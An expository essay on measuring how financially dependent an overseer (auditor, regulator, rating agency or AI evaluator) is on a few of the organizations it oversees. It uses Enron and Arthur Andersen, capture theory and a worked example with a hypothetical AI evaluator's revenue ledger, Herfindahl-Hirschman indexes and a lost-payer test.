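# Measuring an overseer's financial dependence on a few of the organizations it oversees

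## What payer concentration is and why it might signal capture

Payer concentration is the degree to which an overseer's revenue comes from one or a few of the organizations it oversees. An overseer is a body that audits, certifies, rates, evaluates or regulates other organizations, such as an accounting firm that checks a company's books or a government agency that inspects banks. Many overseers get most of their money from the organizations they judge. If one organization supplies much of that money, the overseer has a reason not to offend it and may gradually put that organization's interests ahead of its own job. Capture is the usual name for this shift when it persists. Payer concentration is an attractive warning sign because leniency is hard to observe from outside, while accounts and fee schedules are sometimes public.

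### Who pays the overseers

A financial auditor examines a company's accounts and reports whether investors can rely on them. That company hires and pays the auditor. The Cohen Commission, an inquiry by the American accounting profession, observed in 1978 that this arrangement makes complete independence impossible in practice (cited in Reynolds and Francis, 2000, *Does Size Matter?*).

Certifiers are paid in a similar way. A manufacturer that wants a certificate for its product or factory applies to a certification body and pays for the inspection. Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. They collect most of their rating fees from the borrowers that issue bonds, although the investors who buy those bonds are the ones who depend on the grades. An unhappy client of an auditor, a certifier or a rating agency can usually take its business to a competitor.

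A fee-funded regulator is a public agency that covers its costs by charging the firms it supervises instead of drawing on taxes. The charges are compulsory, so a bank cannot just stop paying its supervisor, but it can sometimes switch to another. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, describe banks that choose their markets or their legal form to come under the least rigorous regulator. When a bank switches, its fees go to the new regulator. Washington Mutual, a savings bank that failed in 2008, was the largest fee-payer of the federal agency that supervised it.

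AI evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities or inspect developers' safeguards. There are few of them so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists a handful of specialized private groups, including METR and Apollo Research, and government institutes in the United States and Britain. Evaluators differ in whether developers pay them. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the group accepts no compensation for assessing risks, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens, the units used to meter model use. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the evaluations in 75 system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models, and finds that developers fund some of the outside groups that help evaluate the models. Illinois's SB 315, quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), moves closer to the practice in accounting by requiring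 each large developer to retain a third party every year to audit its compliance.

### Industry funding share and payer concentration

People who worry about an overseer's finances often ask about its industry funding share, which is the share of its revenue that comes from all the organizations it oversees combined. This is easy to confuse with payer concentration, but the two can differ widely.

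Three agencies each have a budget of $50 million. Each gets $45 million, or 90%, from the industry it regulates and the other $5 million from the legislature. Agency A collects equal fees of $90,000 from 500 firms. Agency B collects $9 million from each of five firms. Agency C collects $30 million from one firm, which is 60% of its budget, and $15 million from smaller firms.

The industry funding share is 90% for each agency, so it doesn't show how differently the loss of one payer would affect them. If one firm stops paying Agency A, the agency loses 0.18% of its budget and might cover the gap by leaving one post vacant. Agency B would lose 18% if one of its payers left, and would probably have to lay off staff. If Agency C lost its main payer, it would have to shrink to two-fifths of its size or find the money elsewhere.

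The two measures can even rank agencies in opposite orders. An agency that takes 70% of its revenue from taxes and 30% from one firm has a low industry funding share, but that firm could withhold far more than any payer of Agency A could.

The industry funding share is still useful. Five hundred firms with a common grievance can lobby together for lower fees or a weaker agency, and an overseer that lives almost entirely on their money has reason to care. But they have to organize first, while the firm that pays 60% of Agency C's budget can act without the others.

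### From revenue to softer findings

The suspicion that payer concentration leads to capture rests on a chain of events:

1. One organization supplies a large part of an overseer's revenue.
2. That organization can withdraw the money, by hiring another overseer, moving to another regulator or ceasing to pay.
3. The overseer's staff expect that harsh findings would lead it to do so.
4. They soften their findings.

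Payer concentration measures exposure, meaning how badly losing a payer would hurt the overseer. Exposure can lead to misconduct, but payer concentration doesn't show whether the overseer has departed from its job, for instance by issuing a clean report when it had grounds for a warning.

Payer concentration doesn't always lead to capture, because any later step in the process can fail. A firm may need a certificate that only one body can issue, so it can't take its business elsewhere. An agency's staff may be confident that the legislature would make up lost fees. Or the overseer may fear a scandal more than losing a client.

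Reynolds and Francis found signs of that last possibility among American auditors. They studied local offices of the Big Five, the five largest accounting firms of the time, because a client that is minor to a worldwide firm can be a major one for the office that serves it. Their sample held 2,439 companies that had losses or negative operating cash flow in fiscal 1996. Offices were more likely to give their larger clients a going-concern report, which is an auditor's warning that a company may not survive the coming year. If dependence on fees had made the offices lenient, larger clients should have been less likely to get one. Reynolds and Francis suggest that offices were stricter because a bad audit of a big client is ruinous. A legal claim for a 10% fall in the market value of General Motors, for example, would have exceeded the annual global revenue of any Big Five firm.

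That is evidence against assuming that high concentration means capture, but the study covers only one year and estimates each client's weight from its sales instead of the fees it paid. It also assumes that auditors report objectively on smaller clients and tests whether they treat large ones differently, so it would not detect an office that was lenient with every client.

Francis sent the paper to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in September 2000, when the commission was considering banning auditors from consulting for the companies they audit. He signed his letter as KPMG Distinguished Research Professor, a title that tied him to one of the Big Five accounting firms. A reader would want to know about that tie, but would still have to find a fault in the statistics before rejecting the result. Similarly, people should know when an overseer depends on one dominant payer, but they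 should find a fault in its work before dismissing it.

An overseer with low payer concentration can still be captured. Carpenter and Moss list several routes to capture that don't require fee income, including threats of political or legal retaliation, the prospect of a job in the industry, and long familiarity, which leads officials to see problems as the firms do. Agency A could be captured in any of these ways even with its 500 small payers.

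### Where the idea comes from

Modern suspicion of regulators owes much to *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Firms want to use the state's power to coerce, above all to keep out new rivals. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not allowed any new trunk airline to start up since the board's creation in 1938. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article doesn't use the phrase "regulatory capture", but the idea has been associated with him ever since.

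Stigler wrote about political parties rather than agency budgets. In his account, an industry gives parties votes and resources such as campaign contributions, and the parties deliver the regulation in return. Two of his remarks still bear on payer concentration. He conjectured that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into a campaign for legislation, because each firm in a large, scattered industry is tempted to let the others bear the cost. He also thought it futile to lecture the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads and was notorious for favoring them. He argued that anyone who wanted a different commission would have to change its political support and "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers."

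The focus on single payers rather than whole industries came from accounting research. In *Auditor size and audit quality*, Linda DeAngelo (1981) argued that large audit firms are more independent because they have many clients and so rely less on any one of them. Her argument depends on a client's weight relative to the auditor's whole clientele, and every measure of payer concentration is based on that ratio.

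### What would prove capture

Stigler advised researchers to infer a regulation's purpose from who gains by it. Carpenter and Moss think this advice has led to many careless accusations, since almost any regulation benefits somebody. They define regulatory capture as a consistent or repeated turn of regulation away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry, brought about by the industry's own intent and action. To support a charge of capture, the accuser must therefore state what the public interest requires, specifically enough that others could show the statement to be wrong. The accuser also needs evidence that policy moved away from that standard and toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry knowingly pushed for the change, with enough effect to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

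Neither a motive nor a good story proves capture. Carpenter and Moss illustrate this with an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more it will incline to the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it shows only that one interested party predicted capture. Similarly, finding that one firm pays 60% of an agency's budget doesn't prove capture, but it is a reason to examine the agency's decisions.

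*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in New Rambler Review, called the definition exceptionally demanding. Carpenter and Moss concede in a footnote that even in their closest case, the Civil Aeronautics Board, there is no firm proof that the airlines caused the shift. The definition is hard to meet partly because people disagree about what the public interest is. For many overseers, it is easier to measure the shift against their mandate, the job that a law, a contract or a professional standard assigns them. For example, American auditing standards require an auditor to consider whether there is substantial doubt that a company can continue for another year, so a researcher can check how often auditors raised that doubt when the company's figures warranted it. Measured this way, capture is an overseer's persistent shift away from its mandate and toward the interests of those it oversees.

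The requirement of intent is harder to reconcile with payer concentration. A firm that supplies most of an overseer's revenue may never have to ask for anything, because the staff can work out for themselves how much revenue a hostile report would cost. If they soften their reports for that reason, the overseer has shifted from its mandate even though the payer has done nothing, and Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture. They are right to require intent before accusing the payer. But the shift matters to someone deciding whether to trust the overseer's reports, whether or not the payer intended it, and evidence about the overseer's findings is enough to establish it.

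Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and they suspect that weak capture is fairly common. Payer concentration might therefore reduce the benefit of oversight without eliminating it.

### Payers that grow quickly

An AI-run organization is one in which AI systems make most operating decisions, including what to buy and whom to pay. If such organizations grow much faster than the bodies that oversee them, an overseer could become dependent on one of them within a few years. For example, if one payer supplies 5% of an evaluator's revenue and doubles its payments every year while all other income stays flat, it will supply about 30% after three years and about 46% after four. Today's evaluators have little room to absorb such a change, since *Key Institutional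 Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes their work as already relying on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

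## Counting the money: which payments, which payers, which budget

To measure payer concentration, an analyst divides what one payer gives an overseer by everything the overseer receives. Both numbers depend on what the analyst chooses to include, so two honest analysts can get very different shares from the same books. For example, a hypothetical AI evaluator receives $20 million a year and tests models made by three companies, Labs A, B and C.

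| Source | What it provides | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | Testing fees | 5 |
| Lab A | Fees for advice | 1 |
| Lab A | Computing credits | 2 |
| Lab A's subsidiary | Fees | 1 |
| Lab B | Fees | 3 |
| Lab C | Fees | 2 |
| Foundation with most of its wealth in Lab A shares | Grant | 4 |
| Government | Grant | 2 |
| **Total** | | **20** |

Lab A's own testing fees make up $5 million of the evaluator's $18 million in cash revenue, or 28%. Other ways of counting give 45% or 65%.

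### What counts as a payment

The ledger should include everything of value that the evaluator would miss if the payer withdrew it. Lab A's fees for advice and testing buy different services, but they fund the same salaries and Lab A can cancel both. Including the advice fees raises Lab A's share to 33%.

Counting only audit fees can miss more than half of what a company pays its auditor, as it would have with Enron. Enron was an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding losses and debts from investors. Arthur Andersen, one of the Big Five accounting firms, had audited it since 1985. A U.S. Senate subcommittee found that Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

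The two services also overlapped. Andersen did internal auditing and consulting for Enron alongside the outside audit, and charged $5.7 million for advice on two groups of transactions whose accounting it also had to judge. An overseer that can relabel its services can make its testing or audit fees look small without changing the total it receives. Laws that limit audit fees define that total in various ways, but a measure of dependence should include fees for every service.

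Grants should be counted even when the donor gets nothing in return, since an evaluator can lose a grant as easily as a contract. Leaving them out can also make the evaluator look more dependent on a payer than it is. Without the grants from the foundation and the government, the evaluator would appear to receive only $14 million, with 64% of it coming from Lab A and its subsidiary.

In-kind support must be given a dollar value to be counted. Computing credits can be valued in at least three ways: at what they cost Lab A to provide, at what Lab A charges the public for them, or at what the evaluator would pay for equivalent computing elsewhere. The last of these, the replacement cost, is the right value to use when measuring dependence because the evaluator would have to pay it if the credits stopped. In the example it is $2 million. If the credits cost Lab A $500,000 to provide and had a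 list price of $5 million, Lab A and its subsidiary would supply 41% of the evaluator's revenue at Lab A's cost, 45% at replacement cost, and 52% at list price.

The credits must go into both the numerator and the denominator. If an analyst adds them to Lab A's payments but still divides by the $18 million of cash revenue, the share comes out at 50%, which is too high because the denominator omits the credits the evaluator received.

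Credits that work only for testing Lab A's own models are harder to classify. If Lab A left, the evaluator would no longer need them, so they are closer to a cost of the test than to income. The $2 million in the example is for computing that the evaluator uses in all its research and would otherwise have to buy.

Early access to an unreleased model cannot be given a replacement cost, because only its developer can provide it. An evaluator may depend on that access more than on any fee, but inventing a price for it would make the ledger less reliable. It is better to list access separately and note which company grants it and whether that company can withdraw it.

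### Who counts as one payer

Lab A and its subsidiary have different names and may have separate bank accounts, but Lab A's managers can stop both payments, so the ledger should treat them as one payer group. Companies already group customers this way in their accounts. Paragraph 34 of the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 8 Operating Segments* (IFRS 8) requires companies with publicly traded shares or bonds to disclose any customer that supplies 10% or more of their revenue, along with the amount. Entities that the company knows to be under common control count as a single customer.

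Under this rule the subsidiary's $1 million counts as Lab A's, which brings Lab A's share to 45%. If the analyst grouped payers by name instead, Lab A would have 40% and the subsidiary would appear to be a small, unrelated customer with 5%. If Lab A paid its $9 million through nine subsidiaries at $1 million each, grouping by name would hide Lab A's share and show Lab B as the largest payer among the labs, with 15%.

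Government bodies are difficult to group. In *Information about major customers*, the International Accounting Standards Board chose to treat a government and everything it controls as one customer, although some respondents had warned that this could be difficult. The board later softened the rule, and since 2011 companies have had to judge how economically integrated the bodies are. An evaluator could make the same judgment. Grants from two ministries with separate budgets might count as coming from two payers, but they should count as coming from one if the same minister can cut both.

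The rule needs two changes to suit an overseer's ledger. First, the ledger must include gifts and in-kind support, because the rule covers only revenue from transactions with customers. Second, the ledger must name the payers, which the rule lets a company withhold. Investors may only need to know that a company relies on one buyer, but someone reading an evaluator's report on Lab A needs to know whether the evaluator relies on Lab A.

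The rule also depends on what the company knows about its customers, and a payer can conceal who controls it. In 1997 Enron needed an independent partner to keep the debts of a partnership called JEDI out of its own accounts. The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Petitioner's Amended Complaint* against several Andersen accountants alleges that Enron controlled the supposedly independent partner, Chewco, through an employee named Michael Kopper. Enron's finance chief told a committee of Enron's board that Chewco was not affiliated with the company. Kopper and an associate put in about $125,000 of their own money and recovered more than that through a fee within days.

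Andersen had audited JEDI since 1993. A list of Andersen's clients by name would have shown JEDI as a separate payer, but anything JEDI paid for its audit should have been counted with Enron's fees. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it should have included both JEDI and Chewco in its accounts from 1997 onward.

Checking Chewco's ownership alone would not have exposed the connection, because Kopper was its ultimate owner when it bought into JEDI. The court-appointed examiner in Enron's bankruptcy found the same problem with LJM2, an investment partnership that served as the "independent" party in many of Enron's deals even though senior Enron officers controlled and managed it. An evaluator should therefore ask each payer both who owns it and who could order its payments to stop.

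### Should the foundation's grant count as Lab A's money?

Most of the foundation's wealth is in Lab A shares, so the foundation depends heavily on Lab A, but that doesn't establish whether either controls the other. If the foundation holds most of the votes in Lab A, the two are under common control and the grant belongs to Lab A's payer group. If it holds 2% of the votes and has independent trustees, they are separate payers under the common-control rule.

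There is still a case for attributing the grant to Lab A. A report that Lab A's newest model is dangerous could lower the company's share price and leave the foundation with less to give away. The trustees may also have made their fortunes at Lab A and remain loyal to it. The U.S. Senate subcommittee took a similarly broad view of financial ties when it examined Enron's directors, whose job was to oversee the company's managers. It listed the Enron Foundation's $1.5 million pledge to a cancer center that two of the directors had led as a tie to Enron. It also listed gifts from Enron and the Lay Foundation to a university and its research center, which employed another director.

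However, those foundations bore the names of Enron and its chairman, Kenneth Lay, which suggests a closer connection than owning shares. Lab A's managers can't cancel a grant from an independent foundation, and the foundation's trustees might even pay for strict tests because they worry about what Lab A is building.

A fall in Lab A's share price would also put less financial pressure on the evaluator than a reader might infer from the 65% figure. Suppose Lab A shares make up 80% of the foundation's wealth and a harsh report lowers their price by 20%. The foundation would lose 16% of its wealth. If it cut its grants in proportion, the evaluator would lose $640,000, compared with the $9 million it would lose if Lab A and its subsidiary stopped paying.

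Lab A therefore cannot withdraw 65% of the evaluator's revenue when it has no say over the grant. The 65% figure is more useful for judging what would happen if Lab A failed. If its shares became worthless and the foundation cut its grants by 80%, the evaluator would lose $12.2 million in all, or 61% of its revenue. The evaluator should report 45% as Lab A's share and 65% as an upper figure, with a note on the foundation's holdings and trustees. If the people who run Lab A also control the foundation, the evaluator should report 65% as Lab A's share.

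| What the analyst counts as Lab A's money | Lab A ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing fees only, against cash revenue | 5 | 18 | 28% |
| Plus fees for advice | 6 | 18 | 33% |
| Plus computing credits | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| Plus the subsidiary's fees | 9 | 20 | 45% |
| Plus the foundation's grant | 13 | 20 | 65% |

### Whose budget is the denominator?

After Enron failed, Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, denied that fees had made his firm less vigilant. According to the magazine CFO, he replied that Andersen was a $10 billion organization and that Enron was "a fraction of 1 percent of our fees." He was answering a claim that Enron paid $100 million a year, which would have been 1% of $10 billion. But his description fits the $52 million that Enron paid in 2000. The Los Angeles Times' *Andersen's Reputation in Shreds* put the firm's annual revenue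 at $9 billion, which makes Enron's share about 0.6%.

Enron mattered far more to the Andersen staff in Houston who handled its audit than to the firm as a whole. The worldwide figures don't list the Houston office's revenue separately, so we can't calculate Enron's exact share of it from them. Enron's $52 million in fees would have been 10% of the revenue of an office that took in $520 million, or 26% for an office that took in $200 million. Andersen's 85,000 employees brought in an average of about $106,000 each, so Enron's fees equaled the revenue from about 490 of them. A worldwide firm could absorb the loss of those fees, but a single office might have had to dismiss many of its staff.

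The office would also have struggled to find another client like Enron. Enron's $25 million audit fee for 2000 exceeded all but one of the audit fees reported by companies in the Dow Jones industrial average, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Audit Fee Raises Some Brows* (2002). Those companies paid an average of $9 million, so replacing Enron's audit fee alone would have taken almost three average Dow clients.

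Researchers have used different denominators. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners*, the researcher Larcker describes a study that divides each client's fees by the accounting firm's total revenue. The study found more careful accounting where the firm depended more on the client. But within one firm, every client's fees are divided by the same total, so the measure only ranks clients by fees. A $5 million client that keeps a small office open ranks below a $20 million client that a large office could easily do without. Reynolds and Francis avoided this problem by measuring each client against its local office instead of the whole firm.

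*Did Houston clients of Arthur Andersen recognize publicly available bad news* found that the earnings of Andersen's Houston clients were slower to reflect bad news than those of Houston companies that hired other large auditors. That comparison can't show whether the cause was the Houston office or Andersen as a whole, or whether fees played a part. Andersen did hold the office responsible for other failings. Investment Executive reported that the firm dismissed the lead partner on the Enron account and installed new management in Houston after the destruction of Enron documents came to light.

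A worldwide denominator would make sense if the wider firm could overrule a local office that was afraid of losing its client. Andersen as a whole could afford to lose Enron, and it had specialists outside the Houston team who could object, but it didn't correct that team. In February 2000, as Enron developed a set of hedging deals, one senior partner wrote that he believed the entity at the center of them was "nonsubstantive", according to the Enron bankruptcy examiner. A year later, senior partners discussed how Enron's riskier methods affected its accounts and decided to keep it as a client. A week after that, Andersen met Enron's audit committee but didn't share the analysis. In March 2001 Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the Enron work, and the U.S. Senate subcommittee found that it did so at Enron's request.

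The denominator can be too small. A team that works full time for one client gets 100% of its revenue from that client, but the staff may have little to fear from losing it if the firm would move them to other work. An individual partner may also have little to fear, unless the partner's pay or promotion depends on keeping the client. Häkkinen's (2018) master's thesis, *Client's Economic Importance and Audit Quality*, examined how a client's economic importance to the partner in charge relates to the chance of a going-concern warning.

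The most useful denominator is the budget of the smallest unit that writes the findings and would have to cut jobs if the payer left. The overseer should report that share next to the share for the whole organization. Suppose the invented evaluator has a $7 million team that tests whether models can help with hacking, and all of Lab A's testing fees go to that team, supplying 71% of its budget. If the evaluator would close the team when Lab A left, the team's staff have the 71% in mind when they write about Lab A. The 45% share for the whole evaluator is a better guide if the evaluator would use other money to keep them on.

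### Which year's money?

A financial year is a natural period for the ledger, but evaluators are often paid in a different year from the one in which they do the work. Suppose Lab A pays the evaluator $15 million in advance for three years of testing. If the analyst counts the money when it arrives, Lab A and its subsidiary supply 63% of revenue in the first year and 27% in each of the next two. Spreading the fee evenly over the three years gives the correct share of 45% in each year. Averages across several years can smooth out one-off payments, but they also hide growth in a payer's share. If revenue stays level while a payer's share rises from 15% to 30% and then 45%, the three-year average is 30%, which understates the evaluator's current dependence on that payer.

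Signed future contracts matter too, because an evaluator can lose them by offending a payer today. The analyst should count them separately from current payments, by dividing next year's signed payments from Lab A's group by next year's signed payments from everyone. If only Lab A's group and the government have signed, for $9 million and $2 million, the group accounts for 82% of the evaluator's signed revenue for next year. The 82% share will fall if the other payers renew, but until they do, the evaluator has more reason to keep Lab A happy than its current accounts suggest. Adding the $9 million to the group's current payments and dividing by this year's $20 million would give 90%, which is meaningless because it compares two years of payments with one year of revenue.

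Staff may also care about money that nobody has promised. When Andersen decided in February 2001 to keep Enron as a client, a primary consideration was the $100 million in fees it could receive, according to an internal email reported by CNN Money (2002). That was almost twice what Enron had paid the year before. Outsiders can't verify hopes like these, so the ledger has to leave them out. An overseer trying to win more work from a large payer may therefore be more dependent on it than the ledger shows.

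## Calculating dependence: shares, indexes and the cost of losing a payer

After the analyst groups the payers, the invented evaluator's $20 million ledger has five lines. Lab A's line includes its subsidiary's fees and its computing credits. The foundation has a separate line because the analyst assumes Lab A doesn't control it.

| Payer group | $ million | Share of total revenue | Share of the labs' money |
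|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 9 | 45% | 64.3% |
| Lab B | 3 | 15% | 21.4% |
| Lab C | 2 | 10% | 14.3% |
| Foundation | 4 | 20% | |
| Government | 2 | 10% | |

### The two simplest measures

The three labs pay $14 million, so the industry funding share is 70%. This is the share of its revenue the evaluator would lose if every lab stopped paying, for instance because a legislature repealed the law requiring them to buy tests. The figure doesn't measure how unevenly the labs divide the bill.

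The largest-payer share is 45%. It is easy to explain, and an analyst needs only two figures to calculate it, but it leaves out every payer except Lab A. One evaluator might get 45% of its revenue from Lab A and 1% from each of 55 other labs, while another gets 45% from Lab A, 45% from Lab B and 10% from a government. Both have a largest-payer share of 45%. But if Labs A and B both fail a safety test, the second evaluator could lose 90% of its revenue by publishing the results.

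### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) takes the other payers into account by summing the squares of all the payers' shares. Albert Hirschman published a version in 1945 in a book on foreign trade and national power, and Orris Herfindahl developed the modern form in a 1950 dissertation on the American steel industry. Economists mostly use it to measure how far a few companies dominate a market.

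The HHI equals 1 when one company has the whole market and 1/n when n companies have equal shares (Naldi and Flamini, 2014, *The CR4 index and the interval estimation of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*). An HHI of 0.25 therefore corresponds to four equal payers, and dividing 1 by any HHI gives the effective number of payers. The U.S. Department of Justice squares percentages instead of fractions, so its scale ends at 10,000.

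For all five of the evaluator's payers, the calculation is:

0.45² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.285

The index is equivalent to having about 3.5 payers of equal size. Squaring the shares gives large payers most of the weight, so Lab A accounts for 71% of the index although it supplies 45% of the money.

The evaluator doesn't test the foundation or the government, however, and neither has a model that it could report on. An analyst who wants to measure dependence on the labs should leave them out, and can do so in two ways. Keeping the labs' shares of total revenue gives:

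0.45² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.235

Using their shares of the $14 million that the labs pay gives:

0.643² + 0.214² + 0.143² = 0.48

The 0.48 figure corresponds to 2.1 effective payers. Three labs pay the evaluator, but their payments are almost as concentrated as if two labs paid equal amounts. Calculating the effective number from 0.235 would be a mistake, because that gives 4.3 payers when there are only three labs.

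The two results differ by a factor equal to the square of the industry funding share, which is 0.70. Each lab's share of total revenue is its share of the labs' money multiplied by 0.70. For example, Lab A provides 64.3% of the labs' money, so it provides 45% of total revenue. Squaring every lab's share also squares the 0.70, so the index over total revenue is 0.70² × 0.48, or 0.235.

The 0.235 figure thus combines how much of the evaluator's money comes from labs with how unevenly the labs divide it. Very different evaluators can get the same result. An evaluator that receives half its revenue from one lab and half from taxes has an index of 0.25, as does one that receives a quarter of its revenue from each of four labs. Losing a lab would cost the first evaluator half its revenue and the second a quarter. An overseer should therefore publish its industry funding share and the index over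 industry money separately, as 70% and 0.48 in the example.

The HHI also doesn't show the size of the largest payer, so it should never replace the largest-payer share. An all-payer index of 0.285, for example, could come from an evaluator with three payers at about 30% each and a fourth at 9%, or from one with a single payer at 53% and many tiny ones.

Errors in grouping payers distort the index. Treating two payers as one raises the HHI by twice the product of their shares. If the analyst had listed Lab A's subsidiary separately, with 5% of revenue next to Lab A's 40%, the index over total revenue would have been 0.195, which is 0.04 too low. Labs that coordinate without a common owner need a different adjustment, which belongs in the discussion of AI-run organizations.

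No one has established the level at which an overseer's HHI becomes dangerous. Under the 2010 American merger guidelines, which Naldi and Flamini reproduce, a market was highly concentrated when its index exceeded 0.25. That threshold was meant to help officials decide whether a merger would harm competition, so it can't be used to determine how many payers an overseer needs before its staff feel free to criticize one of them.

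### Does a high index predict financial trouble?

Studies of nonprofits don't support the intuitive view that an organization with concentrated revenue is financially fragile. American nonprofits are a good test because they report their income by source on their tax returns, and researchers have calculated HHIs from those reports since 1991.

Chikoto, Ling and Neely (2016), in *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research*, studied 103,701 American nonprofits. They predicted each one's 2003 revenue from its usual level and the trend over time, then measured how far the actual figure differed. After they allowed for differences such as size, age and debt, concentrated revenue was no more volatile than diversified revenue. But Carroll and Stater had earlier found that diversified nonprofits were more stable.

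The concentrated organizations also grew faster. When Chikoto and colleagues divided revenue into seven or thirteen sources, full diversification was associated with about 8 percentage points less growth over five years than reliance on a single source. The typical nonprofit in the sample grew by 25%. One group in the study somewhat resembles an evaluator that sells tests, because its members had several kinds of earned income, such as program fees and membership dues, but little variety in their donations or investments. In that group, diversified organizations had more volatile revenue and slower growth.

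Other studies had similar findings. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* covers 11,335 organizations from 2003 to 2020 and reports that diversification harmed their finances. An analysis in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Truth or Consequences* found that a nonprofit's dominant source of revenue predicted its profitability better than the number and diversity of its sources. One reason it gives is that each new line of business requires new skills and systems, which cost money.

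There is reason to doubt that these findings about nonprofits apply to evaluators. If they do, evaluators that accept a dominant payer may grow faster than those that turn one away.

Chikoto and colleagues measured concentration across types of income, such as government grants and program fees, not across individual payers. The evaluator's ledger has $14 million of earned income, if the computing credits count as earned, and $6 million of grants, so its HHI by type is 0.58. If Labs B and C left and Lab A paid the whole $14 million, the HHI by type would still be 0.58, but the HHI for the labs' money alone would rise from 0.48 to 1.

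Chikoto and colleagues give a similar warning about broad categories. One organization has income streams of $1, $49 and $50, and another has streams of $25, $25 and $50. Merging the first two streams gives both organizations an HHI of 0.50, while keeping them separate gives 0.49 and 0.375. The choice of categories also affected the study's results. In the full sample, the link between concentration and growth disappeared when the researchers used only three or four income sources.

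The study could also have missed the worst cases. It required revenue figures for both 1998 and 2003, so it excluded any nonprofit that lost its main funder and closed in between. And an organization with one loyal funder has very steady revenue until the year the funder leaves.

The evidence therefore gives little reason to treat the HHI as a forecast of financial trouble. The index still describes how an overseer's income is divided among its payers, but an analyst who wants to know the effect of losing one should calculate it directly.

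### What would happen if Lab A left?

According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*, an organization that gets all its money from government contracts may not survive losing them, while losing half its income is serious but not necessarily fatal. Whether an organization survives such a loss depends on its costs and savings, which none of the shares or indexes include.

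The lost-payer test removes one payer from the accounts and calculates how long the overseer could keep operating. Suppose the evaluator spends $19 million a year and has $4 million in reserve. If Lab A left, the evaluator would lose $9 million a year in revenue and have $11 million a year left. It would also save the $3 million a year it spends on Lab A's work, so its costs would fall to $16 million. The reserves would cover the resulting gap of $5 million a year for 9.6 months.

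In general, the annual gap is the lost revenue minus the costs that end with the payer's work, minus any surplus the overseer was already making, which is $1 million for the evaluator. Dividing the reserves by the gap gives how many years the reserves would last. The table shows the same calculation for every payer, assuming that $1 million of costs would end with Lab B's work and another $1 million with Lab C's.

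| Payer that leaves | Lost revenue ($ million) | Costs that end ($ million) | Annual gap ($ million) | How long reserves last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 9 | 3 | 5 | 9.6 months |
| Foundation | 4 | 0 | 3 | 16 months |
| Lab B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 years |
| Government | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| Lab C | 2 | 1 | 0 | No limit |

The government pays $1 million less than Lab B, but losing either would leave the same gap in the evaluator's budget. Without Lab B, the evaluator would no longer need to run the tests that Lab B's fees pay for, but without the government's grant it would still need the staff and offices that the grant supports. Losing general funding can therefore leave a larger gap than losing the same amount in fees.

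The costs in this test must include the $2 million of computing that Lab A provides for free, because the ledger includes it as revenue. An analyst who took costs from the cash accounts would use $17 million instead of $19 million, calculate a gap of $3 million, and conclude that the reserves would last 16 months.

The answer also depends on how much of the reserve the evaluator can use. If donors had set aside $1.5 million of it for particular projects, the remaining $2.5 million would last six months. A contract that required Lab A to give six months' notice would add six months to either figure. The evaluator can compare the total with the time it would need to find new clients. If finding them would take a year and Lab A could leave without notice, the evaluator would need $5 million in usable reserves, $1 million more than its full reserve.

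An overseer can pass the lost-payer test even though the staff who write about its biggest client have good reason to fear losing that client. Some of the $3 million in costs that end with Lab A's work are the salaries of the people who test Lab A's models, and those people could lose their jobs long before the reserves ran out. If no new money arrived, the evaluator would also have to cut $5 million, or 31%, from its remaining costs.

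### Estimating the index from partial data

Outsiders rarely see a full ledger. A journalist might learn only that the evaluator's two largest payers supply 45% and 20% of its revenue. Those two shares are enough to set upper and lower bounds on the all-payer HHI.

The index can't be lower than the sum of the known squares, 0.45² + 0.20², which is 0.2425. It would approach that minimum if the other 35% came from many tiny payers. The two known payers are the largest, so no other payer supplies more than 20%, and the others together add at most 0.35 × 0.20, or 0.07. The journalist can therefore place the index between 0.24 and 0.31. Its true value is 0.285.

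Naldi and Flamini give a slightly lower maximum. Reaching the full 0.07 would take one and three-quarter payers at 20% each, which is impossible. The most concentrated arrangement possible is one more payer at 20% and another at 15%, which gives an index of 0.305. Naldi and Flamini also show how to raise the minimum when the number of payers is known. If the journalist finds out that there are five, the index is lowest when the other three split the 35% equally. The range then narrows to between 0.283 and 0.305.

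Naldi and Flamini (2014), who introduced these limits, found that the range stays quite narrow even when 30% of a market is unknown. It can be narrow with more missing if the smallest known share is small. In their smartphone data, the four largest makers had 57% of the market, the fourth had only 3.8%, and the remaining 43% was unknown. The index still had to lie between 0.131 and 0.147.

The threshold in a disclosure rule can serve the same purpose. Suppose an evaluator earns all its revenue from customers and must disclose every customer that supplies 10% or more. If it reports one customer at 45% and no others, every other customer supplies less than 10%, and its index is between 0.20 and 0.26.

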